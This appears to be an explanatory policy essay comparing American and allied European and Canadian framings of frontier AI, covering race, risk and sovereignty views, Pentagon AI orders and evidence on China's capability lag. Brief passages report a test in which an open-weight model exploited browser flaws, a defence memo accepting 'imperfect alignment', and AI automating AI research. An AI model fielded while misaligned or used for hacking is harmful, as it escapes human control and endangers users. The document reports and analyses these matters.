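# How the United States and its European and Canadian allies frame frontier AI

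## What are frontier AI and AGI, and whose views are being compared?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence that exists at a given time. American companies build most of it, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic have written strategies about it in the past few years, but they describe it differently. The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 with the line "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." A year earlier NATO (2024), the military alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 European countries, had announced a revised strategy for using AI "in a safe and responsible way." In June 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed a package of technology measures. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, explained the package in *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package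 to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) by saying "We cannot afford to depend on others."

The two sides do differ, but less neatly than three short quotations suggest. NATO's announcement was also about accelerating the use of AI, and the United States, as a member, had agreed to the strategy. To judge how far apart the two sides are, it helps to know what they are talking about and whom each of these bodies speaks for.

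### The technology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or computer code. By contrast, a program that only reads X-rays is narrow AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model stops being frontier once clearly better ones appear.

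NATO uses "frontier" more loosely. The official summary of its revised strategy describes "frontier or foundation AI models" as multi-purpose and capable of complex tasks. A two-year-old model that anyone can download for free would fit that description. This matters a great deal in arguments about who is ahead, because a lead is measured against the best current model, though it may matter little to an army choosing software. The lead is usually measured by the capability lag, the number of months by which one group's best model trails another's.

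A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training takes compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. More compute, better algorithms and better data have been among the main drivers of progress, and the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Because chips are physical goods, governments can stop them at a border through export controls, which require a government licence before a product or technology may reach foreigners.

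Most frontier labs keep their best models on servers they control and sell access, which they can withdraw. Other models are open-weight, which means that anyone may download and run their parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. The allies are interested in open-weight models in large part because the developer cannot take a model back once a foreign ministry has the file on its own machines.

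Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a figure from February is out of date by December. Officials who drafted strategies in 2024, including NATO's, were therefore considering much weaker systems than those available to their readers today.

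### AGI, and why its definition matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are working definitions, and official ones differ considerably.

The most quoted American definition of AGI comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It first requires systems to be "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then says they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." These two standards are hard to reconcile because the second is higher and close to superintelligence.

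Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use a much less demanding definition in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study published by the American research organisation RAND. They count AI as AGI once it matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A system could meet this definition and still perform worse than the best people in many fields. They think AGI in this sense could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with substantial uncertainty.

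Congress has legislated on AGI without defining it. In December 2025 it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence." The section's closing clause defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its members will have to decide for themselves what counts as AGI.

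If countries are racing to build AGI, the definition of AGI determines when one of them has won. Under the commission's second test, no country wins until machines beat every expert at everything. The lower bar is easier to reach, and several countries might reach it within months of each other, which would make winning much less impressive.

### What a framing does

To frame a technology is to choose what kind of thing to treat it as, and that choice makes some policies look obvious and others odd. For example, a rule might require labs to let outsiders test a model before release. Someone who sees AI as a race will see the rule as a delay that the rival may not share. Someone who sees AI as a dangerous product will think the rule is the least a government should do. An official who worries mainly about relying on foreigners will want to know who runs the tests and under whose law.

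Race framing describes AI as a contest with China that has a winner and rewards speed. The White House names the prize on its *AI Action Plan* page: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards." This framing leads easily to quick building permits, lighter regulation and export controls on chips.

The best-known statement of the risk framing came in 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They had in mind misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. This framing naturally leads to policies of testing, rules and shared evidence. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues is one product of the Bletchley meeting. Its advisory panel has nominees from China, Canada, the EU, Britain and many other places. The published list has none from the United States, though many people at American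 institutions helped to write the report. Armed forces have their own version of the risk framing, called responsible use, which is the commitment to employ military AI lawfully, accountably, reliably and under human control.

People who frame frontier AI in terms of dependence ask who could cut off their supply, and they look for alternatives. Their goal is AI sovereignty, a state's ability to keep using and governing the AI it needs without another state's permission. Perhaps the bluntest statement of this view is the headline of a Euronews opinion piece, *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). *Europe advances digital sovereignty*, by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports on a European Parliament debate of 16 June 2026 on the Commission's package. It cites an American export ban on high-performance Anthropic models as a sign of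 the danger, though an official in Washington could describe the same ban as protecting an American lead in AI.

These framings often appear together in one document. The White House plan has a heading on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) opens with Europe's place in "the global race for geoeconomic power." In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) combines race and dependence, arguing that to outcompete China, Washington should offer allies a stake in building the technology and not exploit their reliance on it.

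Comparing the policies that each side bases on the word "race" is therefore more informative than counting how often each side uses it. Under the heading "Export American AI to Allies and Partners", the White House plan treats allies as customers whose purchases help America win the race. The Commission wants more European suppliers and fewer foreign dependencies, and it sees being a customer as a large part of the problem.

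### Who speaks for the United States

The American institutions that matter most are the White House, Congress and the Pentagon. The White House sets the administration's position through plans and executive orders, and its language is the most openly competitive of the three. Congress passes laws and controls spending, and it influences military AI mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, call the act one of the few "must-pass" bills each year and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026. Many of these speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards for its own use of AI.

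Congress also takes advice from commissions. One is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which The Washington Times (2024) describes as a "congressionally chartered panel." In November 2024, before Donald Trump's second term, its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. The recommendation is not American policy and binds nobody until Congress acts on it, but it is good evidence of how advisers close to Congress think.

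The Pentagon buys and uses the technology. A September 2025 executive order gave it "Department of War" as a secondary title. Only Congress can change the legal name, Department of Defense, and it still used "Secretary of Defense" in the act it passed that December. Congress set the AGI committee's tasks and deadlines. The committee's two chairmen are the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, the deputy secretary of defense, and the country's second-ranking military officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

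### Who speaks for the allies

From here on, "the allies" means the European members of NATO and Canada. NATO groups them the same way in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), which credits "European Allies and Canada" with financing most of the security assistance to Ukraine.

NATO's texts are an imperfect guide to what these countries think, because the alliance decides by consensus and any of its 32 members, including the United States, can block a text. NATO's *Innovation and technology* explains that the principal political decision-making body is the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, and that a Digital Policy Committee leads on AI. Al Arabiya English's *NATO allies confirm 'ironclad commitment' to collective defense in summit declaration* (2026) reported that Trump was among the leaders who affirmed the Ankara declaration in July 2026. In that declaration, the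 alliance announced that it was "adopting powerful AI models." NATO's texts therefore express American positions as well as those of the other allies, and they probably understate any disagreement, since any government could have blocked wording it did not accept.

NATO also has limited power over what its members do with AI at home. In its January Alliance Digital Strategy, NATO (2026) asks its own bodies to follow the strategy but only advises member states to align with it. Alignment becomes mandatory when a country joins the shared networks that NATO uses for consultation and for the operations it leads. This is for interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together.

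The European Union has a different role from NATO, though 23 of its 27 members belong to both. The EU regulates a market. The Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopt them. Defence remains mainly the responsibility of the member states. The June 2026 package reflects that division, since a footnote in the Commission's communication places initiatives on critical technologies for space and defence outside its scope. The Commission's limited role in defence is one reason it may say less than the Pentagon about AI in war, so saying less would be weak evidence of a European distaste for the subject.

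National governments and their defence ministries are better sources for views on AI in war. Two important ones, Britain and Canada, are outside the EU. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, is in NATO, hosted the Bletchley summit, and has an AI Security Institute that helps run the secretariat of the international safety report. Canada is the only ally in this comparison outside Europe. EU law binds neither country, so their views help test any claim that European regulation explains the allied view.

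Policymakers disagree within both the United States and Europe. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes a December 2025 trip to Paris and Brussels that the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, organised for three state lawmakers from both American parties. The lawmakers were enthusiastic about new AI regulation, while the White House was preparing an order to override some state AI laws. Many of the EU officials they met wanted to lighten Europe's rules. This is a small sample, but it suggests that official positions in Washington and Brussels don't represent all American and European views.

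The comparison raises the questions of whether a lead in frontier AI would be decisive, as those who describe AI as a race assume, and how far Washington and its allies moved apart after Trump returned to office in January 2025. If the allies do see the technology differently, the cause might be their shortage of frontier labs, their laws, their tighter budgets during the war in Ukraine, or their reliance on the United States for both the technology and much of their defence. The divide might also be smaller than the official language suggests.

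## How do American institutions describe the race with China?

American officials use the word "race" for at least three different contests. Some mean a race to be first to build a particular capability, usually AGI. The White House more often means a race for users, won by the country whose chips and models the rest of the world adopts. The Pentagon means a race to equip its troops with AI before an enemy equips its own. A country could win one of these races and lose the others, and each calls for different policies.

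### The race to build AGI

The *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was the first full official American account of the race with China. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The report warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leading AI power within a decade. It called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, for American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, and for federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion.

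The race they described had no single finish line, though, and they wrote that it was unlike the space race to the moon. They treated AI as a stack of talent, data, hardware, algorithms and applications, all of which the country had to be good at.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named AGI as the goal of the race. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad, multi-year authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX rating", which puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers' orders at its suppliers. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is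 loose, because the army ran the original in secret, whereas the commission wanted private companies to do the building with the government as a very large customer.

As evidence that China was racing for AGI, the commissioners pointed to Beijing's investments in civilian and military AI and to the danger that AGI could shift the global balance of power, according to MeriTalk. This is thin support for a top recommendation. China would invest heavily in AI whether or not its leaders cared about AGI, because ordinary AI is useful to factories, hospitals and armies. Better evidence of a race to AGI in particular would be that Beijing has made AGI a goal and is directing money and chips towards it. The claim about the balance of power is separate and depends on whether a lead would be decisive.

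The Manhattan Project comparison has caught on more than the idea of a state project to build AGI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science. In the opening of his order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces, he describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, told reporters that the country was calling on its brightest minds as it had for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. But the order was for a platform that links supercomputers with data, trains scientific models and supports robotic laboratories. The platform may prove very useful, but it is far from a state effort to build AGI.

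### Congress orders a study

In December 2025, Congress addressed AGI specifically in section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, ordering a committee rather than a crash programme. According to the text in AGORA, the secretary of defense had until 1 April 2026 to establish the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Besides its two chairmen, the members include the second-in-command of each armed service, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Congress reserved no seat for the frontier labs. The committee must meet at least once every three months.

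Its main job is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, up to and including AGI. This is unusual for a military bureaucracy, which normally writes rules for equipment it already owns. The members also have to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. Congress gave them a list that ranges from frontier models to neuromorphic computing (chips that imitate the structure of the brain).

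Congress left open whether foreign rivals are pursuing AGI, a question the U.S.-China Commission had treated as settled. The committee must assess what adversaries are likely to do with AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, and the word "any" allows that there may be none. Congress did not name China in the section, though lawmakers very likely had it mainly in mind.

The rest of the mandate reads much more like risk management than a race. Congress wants a strategy for "risk-informed adoption", with ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse. It also asks how commanders will keep control of their missions when they use AI, and how people will be able to override the AI. But the guardrails have to maintain human decisions only "to the extent practical", which leaves a loophole. The members must also work out how to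 defend against an enemy that has AGI.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has set up the committee. The report due on 31 January 2027 should make this clear, because the deputy secretary of defense has to publish the unclassified part. It may also show how the Pentagon defines AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* relied on IBM's definition when explaining the bill to its military readers. The whole section expires on 31 December 2027.

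### The race for users

The term AGI does not appear in the Trump administration's main statement on AI, *America's AI Action Plan*, either in the official introduction or in the three pillars, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The White House wants America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it wants intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. But it identifies the bottleneck as the "limited and slow adoption of AI" by large organisations. It asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how widely American and rival security services have adopted AI tools.

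The White House wants to export the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications and technical standards, to any country willing to join what it calls "America's AI alliance." It says that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error", because those countries would buy from America's rivals. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete export packages and select some of them. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, would then help close deals that met American security requirements.

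The White House uses the word "alliance" in an unusual sense. It describes no council, voting rules or mutual promises among members. A country apparently joins by buying American technology and keeping to American export controls. If Washington bans the sale to China of some component of a chipmaking machine, and a European firm starts selling its own version there, the White House calls this "backfill". The administration would respond to backfill by allies with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to goods that foreigners make with American technology.

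In the plan, the White House also criticises the work of international bodies to which the allies belong. It lists the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development among the organisations that have proposed AI frameworks, which many of the allies helped to write. It complains that too many such efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'", or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

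The White House plan discusses China more than AGI. It contrasts America's stagnant power supply with China's fast-growing grid. It also calls for the United States to counter Chinese influence over technical standards and for American officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

The White House's support for open-weight models is the clearest sign that it sees the race as a contest for users rather than for a single decisive capability. It argues that these models could become "global standards" in parts of business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". Giving a good model away is an excellent way to gain users, but it would be foolish if the model held a decisive capability, because China could download it too.

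The White House also seems to expect any lead to be short. It wants government testers to study American frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly because these models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". This is a sensible reason for testing, but it also concedes that rivals will soon have much the same capabilities, which is less of a problem for a market leader than for a country racing to build a decisive weapon.

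In the National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration made its ambition for other countries to build on American technology part of its general foreign policy. It wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward".

### The race to put AI into the armed forces

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, sent a six-page memo to the Pentagon's leaders and senior commanders. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) uses the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race". Hegseth does not mention China or AGI in the public text. He refers to opponents there only as "adversaries" and "the enemy", and writes far more about the Pentagon's own bureaucracy than about either. A classified annex may well be more specific.

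He says that America already leads its adversaries in military AI and must build on that lead by becoming an "AI-first" force. The memo consists mostly of orders with deadlines, so it shows how people are expected to act on the race framing.

Hegseth orders the military to have the newest frontier models in use "within 30 days of public release", and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A lab that cannot meet that schedule will struggle to win contracts. Thirty days is very little time for the military to run its own tests, so the Pentagon will presumably have to rely a good deal on the labs' own testing before release.

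To make such speed possible, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules the executive branch made for itself rather than laws Congress passed. He wants "blockers" gone in areas including test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks, and he tells officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war." The board can waive a testing rule that exists only as Pentagon policy, but it cannot waive section 1535, which is law.

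Similar rules apply to data. The chief digital and AI office may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines. An official who refuses must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show everyone else how fast the department can move. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration and has one leader,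 who reports progress every month.

Hegseth also changed what the department rewards. Future funding will go mainly to AI tools that score well on use and effect on missions, and planners who hold exercises without meaningful AI can expect a budget review. Counting how often people open a program is easier than finding out whether it helped them, so there is some risk that units will use AI just to be seen using it.

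The most quoted line appears under the heading "Speed Wins", where Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, so a researcher will naturally read the line as a decision to field systems that might not do so. But in the two other places where Hegseth uses the word in some form, he is talking about policies that agree with each other, so "imperfect alignment" could also mean that some offices have not signed off yet. He doesn't say which he means. On either reading, he is telling the department to go ahead, and he doesn't estimate the two risks he compares.

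Hegseth is clearer about responsible AI, which he discusses under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers impose usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. AI companies commonly attach such policies to their products. He gave his procurement chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The effect of this language depends on what American law already forbids.

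This was a change from the White House plan of six months earlier. According to the text in AGORA, the plan told the Pentagon to "continue to refine" its Responsible AI frameworks. It also warned that nobody fully understands how frontier models work inside, and that their unpredictability makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. The White House wanted research to fix this. Hegseth cites the plan as his authority and repeats its urgency, but he leaves out most of its caution.

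The memo is also in tension with section 1535, which became law only three weeks before it. Congress wanted risk-informed adoption, while Hegseth told officials to treat speed as decisive. The deputy secretary has to deliver both, because the job includes receiving the monthly progress reports on the seven projects and co-chairing the AGI committee.

Hegseth devotes one sentence of the memo to allies, saying he intends to "leverage" their access, capabilities, investments and insights in support of shared objectives. He does not address whether allied forces could keep up with a military that changes its models every month, which is an obvious worry for anyone who has to fight alongside it.

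### AI becomes "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the law firm Wiley summarised in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

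The order uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what federal law already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition includes spam filters. Researchers and companies use "superintelligence" for something far more capable. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reported that some experts find the new official term more aspirational than accurate.

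Trump had tried the name out at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The winning name received 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition for Congress.

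This is mostly branding, but the administration did give a reason that belongs to the race framing. Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the president and his staff suggested the new term would commit the government to accelerating the technology against America's adversaries. Wiley's lawyers also warned of trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards. An allied official who reads that Washington is fielding "super intelligence" will have to check whether the term means a system that surpasses human intelligence or an ordinary chatbot.

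On the same day, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes the pact as voluntary.

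The accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, so the White House clearly felt it had to respond to risk, but it chose a response that would not slow anyone down. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order issued in June, had already ruled out "overly burdensome regulation". The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord leaves room for future laws.

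Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the White House's work on AI. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its heads are the director of national intelligence, who monitors foreign rivals, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law on American companies.

The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Hegseth had charged the office with carrying out most of his January memo. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said in a statement that it would use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley did not define "sovereign", but he is very unlikely to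 have meant what European governments mean by it, which is less dependence on American technology.

The department said that its programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). These include the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. But the public can now see less of the office. Vincent found that its new website lists only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. A former military official told her that a lack of transparency creates "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied".

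### What Democrats and Republicans share

American leaders framed AI as a race before the Trump plan. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which started from the premise that the United States must lead the world in the technology. Biden warned that the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors if it failed to act with "responsible speed". He told agencies to adopt frontier models for national security work, to help expand the supply of chips and power, and to protect American labs from foreign spies. These parts of the memorandum closely resemble the Trump plan.

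Biden combined speed with more conditions. He asked the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to test at least two frontier models within 180 days for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with the developers' voluntary cooperation. An accompanying framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden also made international rules for AI one of the memorandum's three main objectives. By contrast, Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley's lawyers.

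The Biden and Trump administrations both let private companies build frontier models. Both restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Trump plan mostly proposes closing gaps in existing controls. The Trump administration also kept government testing. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its plan gives the center the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

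Congress does not fit a simple party pattern either. Leaders of both parties appoint the members of the U.S.-China Commission, which argued for a Manhattan Project while Biden was still president. Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress passed section 1535, which includes guardrails and a human override and leaves open whether adversaries are pursuing AGI at all. The section is closer in tone and substance to Biden's memorandum than to the one Hegseth signed three weeks later.

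## Would a lead in frontier AI be decisive?

Pete Hegseth's view that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment" makes most sense if a lead in AI would be decisive. A decisive lead is one that lets a country win a war against its main rival, or dictate terms to it, before the rival can respond. Hegseth doesn't argue that AI offers such a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In outline, the argument runs:

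1. Advanced AI brings large military or economic power.
2. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead grows.
3. The laggard cannot copy or steal its way back in time.
4. The leader can turn its lead into a lasting advantage before rivals respond.
5. Therefore speed matters more than caution.

### Does better AI bring power?

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He estimated that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and argued that superintelligence could produce that much military progress in a few years. A country one or two years ahead in AI would then have weapons a generation ahead of its rivals'.

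The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to use those products. The last step is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around it. If AI is like that, a country with a slightly worse model may well gain more than its rival if its organisations use AI better.

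Some recent tests support them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test. None of the models, including the two that top the group's capability index, met its standard for an employee. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised.

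Hacking is different because an attacker doesn't have to rebuild a factory first. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

Although GLM-5.3 was more than six months behind the best American models at hacking, it was still good enough to break into a browser with over 200 million users. This is good evidence that AI brings power, but it counts against the view that the power goes to whoever is first.

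### How far behind is China?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable stand-in for China's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

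This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model, so the measurement date matters. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had already been selling access since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. China's lag at that point was about 52 days. Willison also reported that Kimi ranked second in the world that day on another index from the same testing firm.

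Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, a result that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the newer Kimi on three simulated networks and found it comparable to an Anthropic model from June, four months older than Kimi (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

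The three-month figure is probably the low end for China's lag on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, deliberately or not.

### What is a few months worth?

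METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. If both sides follow that trend and one is *m* months behind, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long.

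| Lag | Factor in task length | Laggard's task length when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

A side three months behind has models that can do nearly two days' work unaided, while the leader's can do more than three days' work. That lead is useful, but far smaller than the gap between the two armies in the 1991 Gulf War. A year's lag is much more serious.

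METR also ran a small pilot that gives some idea of how much a better model helps its users. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times on this one task.

The calculation assumes that a lag on one index carries over to task length, which may well be false. The lag already differs between measures, at six to seven months in hacking and three months on a general index. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General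 capability*, argues that no existing scale can show how much better one model is than another.

The doubling time looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the analysis in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, since one plausible error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would mostly affect both sides equally, leaving the ratio between them about the same. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons estimated from benchmarks are more than 30 times those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. If Naam is right, the 27 hours in the table is far too high for ordinary work, but the ratios might still hold.

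Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Raschka compares only publicly available models and warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs hold their best models back for two months longer than Chinese labs do, a three-month lag is really five months, and the factor rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

### Does the lead grow?

Aschenbrenner expected labs to automate their own research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This part of his argument has held up well. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company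 will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI, unless labs deliberately slow down.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. There is also some doubt about how general the speed-up is. Epoch AI found that measured acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

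Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that research is speeding up but doubts that this must continue. Labs test ideas by running experiments on chips, so even a lab with unlimited AI researchers could run short of chips. He thinks the doubling so far rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but a shortage could still slow research later. This is a good objection to the idea of runaway progress, but a weaker one to a growing American lead, because a shortage of chips would hurt China more.

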